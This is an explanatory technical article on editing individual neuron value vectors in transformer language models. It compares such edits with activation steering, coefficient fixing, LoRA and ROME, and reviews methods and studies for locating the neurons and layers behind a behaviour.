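# Choosing where and how to intervene in a language model: value vector editing compared with fine-tuning, steering and other edits

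## Value vectors and the other places to intervene

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its output depends on the text it is given and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. To change a trained model's behavior, for example to stop it producing insults or to correct a factual error, people can change the text, the weights, or the intermediate numbers that the model computes while making a prediction.

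Value vector editing changes only one or more of the fixed vectors that individual neurons add to the model's running state. Each vector typically holds between one thousand and several thousand numbers, so the edit changes very few of the model's weights. What a neuron contributes to a prediction determines whether such a small change is useful, and when a prompt, further training or another kind of edit would work better.

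### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running state at each token position. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematical model that Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues edited in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), the residual stream is 1,536 numbers wide and passes through 28 layers. Each layer adds a correction to the stream instead of replacing it. All layers therefore write into the same space, and a direction in that space can stand for the same feature from one layer to the next.

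A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward network, then processes each position separately. MLP layers hold 75% of the parameters in the Qwen model.

After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the residual stream and the token's output embedding. To do this, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Anything that moves the residual stream towards a token's output embedding therefore makes that token more likely.

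### The MLP layer as a sum over neurons

A plain MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix, the down-projection. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed reading this as a lookup in a memory. Each hidden unit of the layer, or neuron, has a key vector k, which is a row of the first matrix, and a value vector v, which is a column of the down-projection. The match between the input x and the key sets a coefficient m, and the coefficient sets how much of the value vector goes into the residual stream:

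MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

Here f is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones as they are. The value vectors are the same for every input. Only the coefficients vary. ("Value" here has nothing to do with moral values, or with the "values" in attention.)

Current models mostly use a gated version of this layer, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced. Its most common form, SwiGLU, is standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). A gated neuron has two vectors on its key side, a gate vector g and an input vector k, and multiplies the two matches together:

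mᵢ = Swish(x · gᵢ) × (x · kᵢ)

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The layer's output is still a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient, so editing a value vector works the same way in a 2019 model and a 2026 one. Editing the key side is more complicated because when the neuron fires now depends on two vectors together. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron's coefficient can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value vector.

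A neuron has separate weights for what it detects and what it writes, but training often makes the two related. Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between them in 12 models. In the early and middle layers, many neurons write roughly the direction they detect, which strengthens it. Later layers tend to have more neurons that remove the direction they detect. Overwriting only the value vector of such a neuron changes its effect but not what activates it.

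### What a value vector does to the next token

The step from this formula to something a person can read comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Logits are sums, and softmax turns sums into products. When neuron i adds mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream, the probability of a token t with output embedding eₜ becomes proportional to

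exp(eₜ · x) × exp(mᵢ × (eₜ · vᵢ))

The neuron multiplies the token's previous weight by exp(mᵢ × (eₜ · vᵢ)). The score eₜ · vᵢ is static because it depends only on the model's parameters. The coefficient mᵢ depends on the input but is the same for every token. A positive product raises the token's weight and a negative one lowers it. Softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to one.

For example, a model might have two tokens and a residual stream of two numbers. Token A has the output embedding (1, 0), token B has (0, 1), and the state is (1, 1). Both logits are 1, so each token has a probability of 0.50. A neuron with the value vector (−1, 1) then fires with coefficient 2. Its static score is −1 for A and 1 for B, so it multiplies A's weight by exp(−2), about 0.14, and B's weight by exp(2), about 7.4. The new state is (−1, 3), and the probability of B rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

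In a real model, the same calculation runs over the whole vocabulary. Multiplying a value vector by all the output embeddings gives every token a static score, and sorting the scores shows which tokens the vector promotes. This is called vocabulary projection, and it needs no input text. One value vector in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi" among its top tokens.

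Examples like that are easy to pick by hand, so Geva and colleagues drew ten value vectors at random from every layer of GPT-2 (12 layers) and WikiLM (16 layers, trained on Wikipedia text). Graduate students in language processing looked at the top 30 tokens of each vector and noted any pattern shared by at least four tokens. In WikiLM, they matched 55.1% of the top tokens to a pattern, compared with 22.7% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%.

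The random vectors provide a baseline, which is needed because people find patterns in noise. The gap between value vectors and random vectors is wider for patterns of meaning than for patterns of any kind. In GPT-2, annotators assigned 24.9% of the value vectors' tokens to a semantic concept, but only 4% of the random vectors' tokens. They still found no pattern for well over half of the top tokens in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues think the study undercounts patterns, since the annotators saw word fragments without context and needed 8.5 minutes per vector on average. They may be right, but vocabulary projection still gives only a partial description of a neuron, useful as a first look.

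The study also bears on how finely to cut. The combined output of a whole MLP layer turned out to be much harder to read than its parts. Leaving out patterns of stopwords and punctuation, annotators could match only 19.7% of the top tokens of full layer outputs in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2, against 55.1% and 36.7% for single value vectors. More recent work still finds single neurons worth reading: the conclusion of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is in its title. (A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that people train to split a model's internal states into readable features.)

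The multiplication formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that many models apply to the stream, although Geva and colleagues checked that their findings hold with it. The formula also covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A value vector in layer 8 changes the input to every later layer, and those layers may amplify or cancel its effect. Value vectors may also take on new meanings in combination, which examining neurons one at a time would miss.

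### Seven places to intervene

The formula for the MLP layer also shows where one can intervene. The table orders interventions by how much of the stored model they change, from none of it to all of it. "Permanent" means lasting until somebody restores the old weights.

| Place | What changes | How long it lasts | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model reads | While the text stays in the context | At every later token, through attention |
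| Residual stream | The running state, to which extra code adds a vector | While the code runs | Wherever the code adds the vector, whichever neurons fire |
| Coefficient | The number that scales one value vector | While the code runs | Always, if the code fixes the number; only when the neuron fires, if the code rescales it |
| Key vector | The weights that decide when a neuron fires | Permanent | In contexts where the old or the new key makes the neuron fire |
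| Value vector | The vector that a neuron writes | Permanent | Only when the neuron fires, in proportion to its coefficient |
| Whole matrix | Up to every weight in one matrix | Permanent | Depends on the form of the change |
| All weights | The whole network | Permanent | Potentially on every input |

Activation steering usually targets the residual stream. While the model runs, code adds a steering vector to the stream. This vector is a direction, for instance from rude text towards polite text. The weights don't change, so switching the code off restores the original model. The code has to run every time the model is used, whereas an edited weight file already contains the change and needs no extra code.

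Fixing a neuron's coefficient falls between editing its value vector and steering. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues fixed the coefficients of ten value vectors at 3, which cut toxic output by almost half. But a fixed coefficient no longer depends on the input, so the model adds the neuron's value vector to the residual stream at every position, just as it would a steering vector.

A rank-one edit to a weight matrix adds the product of one column vector and one row vector. In a down-projection, the column vector is what gets added to the layer's output, and the row vector determines which combination of coefficients triggers the addition. ROME, a method for replacing single facts, makes a rank-one edit. Editing one value vector is the simplest case, in which the row vector is zero except at one neuron. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank addition,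 a sum of a few rank-one changes, to chosen matrices.

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, counted how many weights each method changes. Their main test model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has 494 million weights, and one value vector in it has 896. A rank-one update to one MLP matrix changed 0.9% of the weights, LoRA on the attention layers changed 4.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning changed practically all of them. These counts can greatly overstate how much freedom a method has. The rank-one update changed about 4.4 million weights, but about 5,800 numbers describe it completely.

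### A steering vector with a switch

Replacing the value vector vᵢ with vᵢ + d changes what the neuron writes from mᵢvᵢ to mᵢvᵢ + mᵢd. The edit therefore adds mᵢd to the layer's output, so d acts as a steering vector whose strength at each token is the neuron's coefficient, mᵢ. When mᵢ is zero, the edit has no effect. Koltcov and colleagues likewise describe edits to the columns of the down-projection as a conditionally activated steering vector.

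The two-token model shows how editing a value vector differs from ordinary steering. If its neuron has the key vector (1, 1) and the ReLU function, the state (1, 1) produces the coefficient 2, as before, and the state (−1, −1) produces 0. Setting the value vector to zero removes the neuron's push towards B. The probability of B falls from 0.98 to 0.50 in the first state and stays at 0.50 in the second. Adding the steering vector (2, −2) after the layer has the same effect in the first state, but in the second, where there was no push to undo, it lowers the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.02.

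Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, give a clean case from a real model. Their editor was itself a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which inspected the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and changed them without any training. The small model often got lost in long, unresolved reasoning on mathematics problems. GPT-6 Astra constructed a direction u meant to separate words of doubt from words of progress, and subtracted it from the value vector of neuron 507 in one late layer. If W is the down-projection, a the list of coefficients and a₅₀₇ the coefficient of that neuron, the layer's new output is

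W′a = Wa − a₅₀₇u

The edit removes the doubt direction from the residual stream in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. This one edit raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 8.35% to 37.80%.

An edit can also use several neurons together to control where it takes effect. In one run that Koltcov and colleagues report, an AI agent trained a detector on the coefficients of 85 neurons in the last MLP layer. The detector recognised when the model was about to choose whether to write a brace in a formula, with false alarms in 0.3% of cases. The agent then wrote a single direction into all 85 value vectors, scaled in each by the detector's weight for that neuron, so the layer adds the direction only where the weighted sum of coefficients is large.

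How much the switch protects can be measured by perplexity, which says how badly a model predicts ordinary text; a rise after an edit signals general damage. Skianis and Likas wrote the same kind of task vector into a model with and without a trigger. The version without one nearly tripled perplexity, and the version with one left it unchanged. *Edits Without Abilities* makes a similar observation

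 about a small model that reads images as well as text. In English text recognition, the 2026 paper reports, a push at every position changed the model's top token about 1% of the time and did not pay off. The same push at the first token of the answer alone changed 0.05% of top tokens, and did.

The switch is a matter of degree, however. Existing keys can make good triggers, but a key written for the task is more selective. Skianis and Likas had frontier models write new tasks into a smaller model's weights, and compared how much the edits added to the residual stream on the task and on ordinary text. When the editor wrote a new key vector along with the value vector, the typical edit added 207 times as much on the task as on ordinary text. The ratio was 39 when the editor changed only value vectors and used the model's existing keys.

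Other edits discriminate far less. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) examined an earlier edit by GPT-6 Astra to 64 value vectors in each of two middle layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Those neurons wrote only 40 to 56% more along the edited direction when the model was stuck in a loop than when it finished its answer. Syed's own edits to the same model barely discriminate at all, because gradient training concentrated them on channels with nearly constant activity in the attention part of the first three layers. One such channel has a mean activity of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067. Changing what such a channel writes adds nearly the same vector at every token. Syed confirmed this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, which then solved 45.8% of 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for a model with an edit confined to such channels and 11.5% for the original.

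Fine-tuning can have much the same effect as steering. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that generalise in surprising ways from scattered facts in their training data, and found that in many cases LoRA had essentially added a constant steering vector. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive conditions under which steering can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning, at least to a first approximation. A change to the weights is selective when the activity that scales it differs between the contexts where the change should act and those where it should not, so editing the weights does not guarantee selectivity.

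That difference determines an edit's locality, the degree to which it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. A trigger can pass one test of locality and fail another. Skianis and Likas found that the largest neurons in 23 working edits had a median activation of 6.1 on the edit's own task and 0.00 on ordinary text, but 4.0 on five other tasks with the same prompt format. The keys were responding to the prompt format, and only 4 of the 23 responded at least twice as strongly to their own task as to the others.

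## Finding the value vectors behind a behaviour

Before editing value vectors, researchers have to find the ones behind the behaviour. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers of 11,008 neurons, and each neuron has one value vector, for a total of 396,288. Researchers narrow these down by reading the tokens a vector promotes, comparing the vector with a probe, measuring the neuron's output on relevant inputs, and switching the neuron off to see whether the behaviour changes. Each method after the first accounts for something the previous one misses.

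### Reading the top tokens

One can run vocabulary projection on every value vector in a model at once, but reading the results is slow. Geva and colleagues' annotators needed 8.5 minutes per vector. At that rate, one person would need about 56,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work, to read the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

A language model can read the token lists instead of a person. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) counted a value vector as toxic if GPT-4o judged any of its ten nearest tokens to be a swear word, a slur or similar. They found 59 such vectors in GPT-2 Medium but only 7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3 in Gemma-2-2B, although all three models readily produce toxic text. Either the larger models spread toxicity over vectors whose nearest tokens are less obviously toxic, or the nearest tokens are a poor guide to what the vectors do in those models.

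A token list doesn't show when the neuron fires or how strongly. Searching by token list also misses vectors that act through later layers and have no readable tokens of their own.

### Ranking by similarity to a probe

A probe turns the search around. Instead of reading vectors and hoping to meet the right one, the researcher first finds a direction for the behaviour and then looks for vectors that point the same way. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, and its weights form a vector p in the same space as the value vectors. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity:

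cos(v, p) = (v · p) / (‖v‖ × ‖p‖)

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used this ranking to look for toxicity in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, holding back a tenth for validation. The probe took the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all token positions, and classified 94% of the validation comments correctly. From the model's 98,304 value vectors they kept the 128 most similar to the probe. Some of these promote swear words. Another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense". A search for a fixed list of swear words would have missed that vector.

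They then subtracted single vectors from the last layer's residual stream as the model generated text, and the text became less toxic. This confirms that the directions affect the output. It is weaker evidence about the neurons, because the subtraction, like a steering vector, acts at every token whether or not the neuron fires.

A ranking of this kind always puts some vector at the top, even if none of the vectors is related to the property. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Medium, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best of 98,304 random vectors would reach about 0.14, so a top score near that level is little evidence of a real relationship. High probe accuracy also has a limited meaning. It shows that a simple classifier can read the property from the model's states, but the model may not use that information.

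### A worked search: how a model recognises a solution

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later study led by Andrew Lee, applied the same method to a model that reasons in steps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 20, 14 and 40 can make 28 as 40 × 14 / 20. The training rewarded correct answers and a fixed format, and the model ended up writing every attempt as a calculation followed by a bracket containing "this works" if it reached the target, or "not" and the target number if it did not. The researchers therefore knew exactly which token showed whether the model had marked an attempt as correct.

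They first applied vocabulary projection to the residual stream at every layer in 300 samples. The late layers projected to tokens such as "SUCCESS", "yes" and "bingo" just before a positive verdict, and to "not" and Chinese words for "does not conform" and "incompatible" just before a negative one.

To find out which weights produce these tokens, they trained a probe at each layer on 327,680 examples. They used the states one step before the verdict, when the next token is only the opening bracket, so the probe could not succeed just by reading off the predicted next token. Accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. Each probe has one direction for "solution found" and one for "not found", and adding either to the residual stream could change the model's verdict, even to a wrong one.

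In each of the 36 layers, they then kept the 50 value vectors most similar to each direction. That left 3,600 candidates out of 396,288 value vectors, or 0.9%, which is few enough to read. For example, vector 8,233 in layer 30 promotes "correctly" and "accurately", and vector 744 in layer 26 promotes Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough" and the German "nicht". Most of the readable candidates were in the second half of the model.

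The token lists also showed why sign matters. Vector 8,233 promotes "wrong", "incorrect" and "invalid" when multiplied by −1. This model's neurons use the Swish activation function, which gives many inactive neurons a small negative coefficient instead of zero. An inactive neuron whose value vector represents failure therefore pushes slightly towards success, and hundreds of these small effects may add up. A search for the vectors behind one verdict therefore has to include those for the opposite verdict.

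### Measuring what a neuron writes

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores how often or how strongly a neuron fires. To include that, one runs the model on relevant inputs, records the coefficients, and computes how far each neuron moves the residual stream along the probe's direction:

contribution of neuron i = mᵢ × (vᵢ · p) / ‖p‖

Suppose two value vectors have length 1. The first has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the probe and a typical coefficient of 0.05, so it contributes 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 in the probe's direction. The second has a similarity of 0.1 and a typical coefficient of 2, so it contributes 0.2. Ranking by similarity puts the first vector far ahead, although the second contributes almost seven times as much. The product also accounts for sign, since a negative coefficient on a vector that points away from the probe gives a positive contribution.

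Yang and colleagues calculated such contributions for every MLP neuron in four models, averaging the coefficients over 20 generated tokens for each of 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. They did this to compare the models before and after preference training, but the same quantity can also be used to rank the neurons of a single model.

Without a probe, one can rank neurons by the size of their whole output, |mᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖. Geva and colleagues did this for 2,000 Wikipedia sentences, looking at updates in which an MLP layer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place. In a 24-layer GPT-2, each of the layer's ten highest-ranked neurons added 1.3 on average to the logit of that token, while ten neurons drawn at random added 0.01 each. Most value vectors have little effect on any one token, so which ones rank highly depends on the choice of inputs.

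A contribution is still correlational evidence, measured along a chosen direction. If the probe has learned something that merely accompanies the behaviour, the formula measures contributions to that instead. Like vocabulary projection, the formula also covers only the direct path to the output.

### Switching neurons off and swapping their coefficients

Finding out whether a neuron matters requires an intervention. Ablation switches the neuron off, usually by setting its coefficient or its value vector to zero. Activation patching replaces an internal number with the one from another run, such as a run on a different prompt or in a fine-tuned copy of the model. If the behaviour disappears after an ablation, the model needed those neurons in that setting. If patching produces the behaviour, the patched neurons are enough to cause it, given the rest of the model.

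Some promising results have failed the two tests. Yang and colleagues took the 256 value vectors most similar to a toxicity probe and set their neurons' coefficients to the averages measured after training with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity from DPO. In the puzzle model, zeroing the "solution found" vectors did not change the verdict.

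Lee and colleagues then searched further upstream, in the attention layers, which each contain several heads. To check an answer, the model has to compare it with the target number in the prompt. When an answer was correct, 33 of the model's 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to that number. Lee and colleagues scored these heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "solution found" neurons, and switched them off one after another.

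Turning off three attention heads, all in layer 17, was enough to stop the model from recognising most of its solutions. On 300 puzzles that the original model had solved and recognised as solved, the model without these heads accepted almost none of the correct answers and kept trying combinations. Five random draws of three heads served as a control. With the three layer-17 heads off, the coefficients of most "solution found" neurons fell to near or below zero. The value vectors had helped locate the cause but were downstream of it.

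A neuron may contribute to a behaviour even if ablating it has no effect, because other neurons may do the same job. When ablation does have an effect, random controls help test whether the neuron is special. A successful ablation still does not reveal the whole mechanism. Lee and colleagues scored the heads in other ways and found different small sets that also disabled the check. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger and more general reasoning model, a comparable set had 351 heads, and the model mostly rejected a correct answer at first and then corrected itself.

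### Causal tracing

For facts, the best-known search method is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 together with ROME. It is a form of activation patching that works on whole layers, and Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, set out how it works. It takes three runs of the model:

1. The model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
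2. The researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and runs the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher repeats the noisy run but copies in one internal state from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and lets the later layers continue from there.

The tracing effect of that state is the probability it restores:

effect = P(Seattle | noisy subject, restored state) − P(Seattle | noisy subject)

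Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of where the model's states carry the fact. Researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring a single layer has little effect. Averaged over many facts, the effects are large in the early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues used this result to choose the layers for ROME. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, the default is layer 6.

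Hase and colleagues found that edits to GPT-J did not generally work better at the layers where a fact appeared to be stored. They took 652 facts that the model knew, used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling each fact, and used ROME to replace the fact with a false statement at each of nine layers. They measured each edit's success with a rewrite score, which is the rise in the probability of the new answer divided by the largest rise possible. The correlation between the rewrite score and the tracing effect at the edited layer was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

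In a regression, the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The first of these numbers probably reflects the failure of one layer more than fine differences among the others, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to explain. But the main finding held when Hase and colleagues scored edits by whether the new answer also appeared after a paraphrased prompt. Layer choice then explained 27.9% of the variation, and tracing added just 2.4 percentage points.

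They also looked for a setting in which tracing would help. They tried other editing methods, a second model, a second dataset, and erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. They also repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. The largest gain in explained variation was 3.2 percentage points. It came from an artificial task that copied the design of tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer to the noisy prompt.

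Their explanation is that a fact builds up gradually across layers, and an edit at one layer can override what other layers have written. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them do. Tracing finds those layers, but it doesn't show which layers could store a new fact.

### Later work on whether location helps

In a reply, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) accept this conclusion but find that choosing a layer is still useful. They edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using five datasets and a more stable version of ROME. They then compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing every fact in a dataset at the single layer that worked best overall. The single layer did almost as well. In Gemma3-12B, 97.6% of edits on one question-answering dataset succeeded with the single layer, compared with 99.97%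 when every fact had its own best layer. The gap was statistically significant in 10 of 15 comparisons, and it was wide on short biographies (85.4% against 93.0%). Within each model, the same few layers tended to work best across datasets, but these layers differed between models.

The best layer therefore appears to depend mainly on the model, not on the fact. It can also be found from a small sample. Datta and colleagues chose a layer by trial edits on a tenth of a dataset, and it did about as well on the other nine tenths as the layer they would have chosen had they seen that data. Their faster method needs no trial edits. For each layer, it computes the gradients of the old and new answers, which show how the layer's weights would have to change to make each answer more likely, and scores the layer by how closely the two gradients agree. This ran 30 to 60 times faster than testing every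 layer and mostly chose better layers than causal tracing did. Causal tracing still did better than random choice, so it has some value when averaged over many facts.

In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring edits, tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with actual edits in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98, but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed with tracing in both models, so tracing had located Dream's facts correctly. The correlation was low because edits worked across a much wider range of layers than the one containing the facts.

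The choice of layers can make only a small difference to how often edits succeed. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to Gemma3 succeeded in 94.8% of cases in the last three layers, 95.2% in layers chosen by tracing and 96.0% in layers chosen separately for each input. However, choosing layers separately for each input gave the worst results on rephrased inputs.

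Researchers have only partly changed how they choose layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) still takes its layers directly from causal tracing on 100 prompts per model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traces first, then compares eight candidate ranges of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each, which is safer.

### Attention matrices or MLP matrices

Attention weights are the main alternative to MLP weights as a place to edit. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) made the clearest direct comparison in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. Their method, MEND, trains small helper networks to turn the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning would make for a single correction into a more targeted one. They applied it to the MLP matrices in the last few layers of four models, and then to the attention matrices in the same layers. The table gives the share of edits that succeeded, counting rephrased versions of the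 input as well.

| Model | Attention matrices | MLP matrices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion weights) | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 54% | 88% |
| T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 63% | 88% |
| T5-XXL (11 billion) | 78% | 89% |

The MLP edits also did less damage than the attention edits in the two GPT models. In GPT-J, the MLP edits raised perplexity by 0.031 and the attention edits raised it by 0.122.

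Mitchell and colleagues suggest that MLP layers may store the kind of high-level concepts that such edits change, or may simply be easier to edit because they hold most of the weights. The experiment did not match the number of weights, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also changed entire matrices, so it supports editing MLP layers but does not show that editing a single value vector would be enough.

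This result is consistent with the puzzle model, where three attention heads controlled the verdict, because those heads compare two numbers in the context, while MEND's edits change stored answers and continuations. A behaviour that depends on looking something up in the prompt is a poor candidate for value vector editing, even if the value vectors that respond to it are easy to interpret.

### Feature directions as a guide and as a filter

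Sparse autoencoders offer another way to choose where to edit. A sparse autoencoder converts an internal state into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the state by adding up one direction for each non-zero number. Each direction is called a feature, and many features have a recognisable meaning. Features might help both to locate a skill and to restrict an edit to that skill's features.

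Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, tested both uses on Gemma-3-4B-IT, which has 34 layers. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 3,865 number theory problems and took the difference between the new and old weights as the edit. They selected the 14 layers where at least one feature was, on average, four times as active on number theory as in other areas. They then added the edit to the original model, either whole or projected onto the directions of the relevant features, which keeps only the part of the edit that lies along those directions.

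| Edit | Size of the change kept | Number theory score | Subjects with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.6% | – |
| Whole, in all 34 layers | 100% | 30.0% | 0 of 7 |
| Projected, in the selected layers | About 2% | 33.9% | 0 of 7 |
| Whole, in the 14 selected layers | 100% | 39.4% | 5 of 7 |

Projection discarded about 97% or more of the weight change. Autoencoders with 16 times as many features kept 3.5% instead of 2.1%, but the gain in number theory got smaller. Lei and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the features, which describe a model's states, and a weight change, which describes how the model computes them. The low rank of the projections may also explain part of the loss. They had a rank of one or three, so they had to discard some of the rank-16 LoRA edit whichever directions they used. A value vector edit avoids some of the mismatch because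 a value vector is itself a direction in the residual stream, but a direction that can be interpreted is not necessarily effective.

The choice of layers, however, determined whether there were five significant gains or none. This supports localisation more than the work on facts does, though the evidence comes from one model and mainly one skill. The same method had only marginal effects when Lei and colleagues applied it to counting and probability. It was also sensitive to the threshold for selecting layers. Raising the threshold from 4 to 4.5 left 11 layers and produced no significant gains, while a different set of 11 layers produced gains in six subjects.

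### When the evidence is enough for an edit

How much evidence an edit needs depends on its purpose. An edit meant to remove a behaviour needs evidence that the model relies on the chosen neurons, which a ranking alone does not provide. Ablating those neurons should weaken the behaviour clearly more than ablating the same number of random neurons from the same layers, ideally ones that fire about as strongly. If it does not, other parts of the model can produce the behaviour without the chosen neurons, and rewriting their value vectors will probably fail to remove it too.

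Adding or redirecting a behaviour requires less knowledge of the original mechanism, because an edit can override what other layers write. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the neuron was responsible for the old behaviour. The edit does need a neuron whose coefficient is large on the inputs it is meant to change and small on others, including those with the same prompt format.

In both cases, the last piece of evidence comes from trying the edit. Where a behaviour is located predicts little about which layer is best to edit, so it helps to make the same small edit in several candidate layers and compare the results on a few dozen examples. Those examples then have to be kept out of the final test.

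## Editing a value vector step by step

After a search identifies a neuron and its layer, the next step is to decide what to do with the neuron's value vector. Researchers describe four operations as interventions on a value vector. These operations differ in whether they change the weight file and whether the neuron has to fire for the change to take effect.

### Four operations

The table compares the operations for a neuron i with value vector vᵢ and coefficient mᵢ. The third column shows the vector each operation adds to the residual stream x, relative to the unedited model.

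| Operation | Formula | Added to the residual stream | Do the weights change? | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the coefficient | mᵢ ← c | (c − mᵢ)vᵢ | No | At every token, while the code runs |
| Adding or subtracting the vector in the stream | x ← x ± βvᵢ | ±βvᵢ | No | At every token, while the code runs |
| Scaling or zeroing the stored vector | vᵢ ← s × vᵢ | (s − 1)mᵢvᵢ | Yes | When the neuron fires |
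| Overwriting the stored vector with w | vᵢ ← w | mᵢ(w − vᵢ) | Yes | When the neuron fires |

Fixing the coefficient overrides the neuron's key side. In the two-token model described earlier, the neuron normally has a coefficient of 2 in the state (1, 1) and 0 in the state (−1, −1). Fixing the coefficient at 3 raises the probability of token B to 0.998 in both states.

Subtracting a value vector from the residual stream leaves the neuron itself unchanged. Lee and colleagues took a value vector from layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium and subtracted it from the stream at the last layer. The neuron in layer 19 kept firing, and the layers in between still received its output.

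Multiplying the stored vector by 0 deletes the neuron's contribution, a factor above 1 strengthens it, and a negative factor reverses it. GPT-6 Astra used all three kinds of scaling when Hu and colleagues asked it to improve two Qwen3.5 models without training. The table shows its edits that changed only value vectors, with scores on questions it had not seen.

| Model | Skill | Edit | Score before | Score after |
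|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | Mathematics | Subtract a direction of length 1 from one vector | 8.35% | 37.80% |
| 0.8B | Medicine | Double 21 vectors in eight layers | 10.57% | 10.81% |
| 9B | Mathematics | Reverse the sign of one vector | 97.70% | 97.35% |
| 9B | Following instructions | Multiply one vector by −32 | 89.30% | 91.14% |
| 9B | Science problems | Zero five vectors and double a sixth | 72.46% | 75.49% |

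GPT-6 Astra discarded the medicine edit and the 9B mathematics edit and kept the original weights. The gain in following instructions was about five of 271 prompts, which could easily be due to chance. Only the first edit made a large difference, and it repaired a model that rarely finished its answers.

The first edit, to neuron 507, counts as overwriting because the new vector is not a multiple of the old one. GPT-6 Astra averaged the output embeddings of "Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", then subtracted the average for eight words that signal progress, including "Therefore", "Thus", "Next" and "Let". It adjusted the result for the model's final normalisation step and scaled it to length 1.

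Zeroing a stored vector has the same effect as fixing its coefficient at 0, because both remove the term mᵢvᵢ. Scaling the stored vector by s has the same effect as multiplying its coefficient by s while the model runs. Researchers can therefore test either edit at run time before changing the saved weights.

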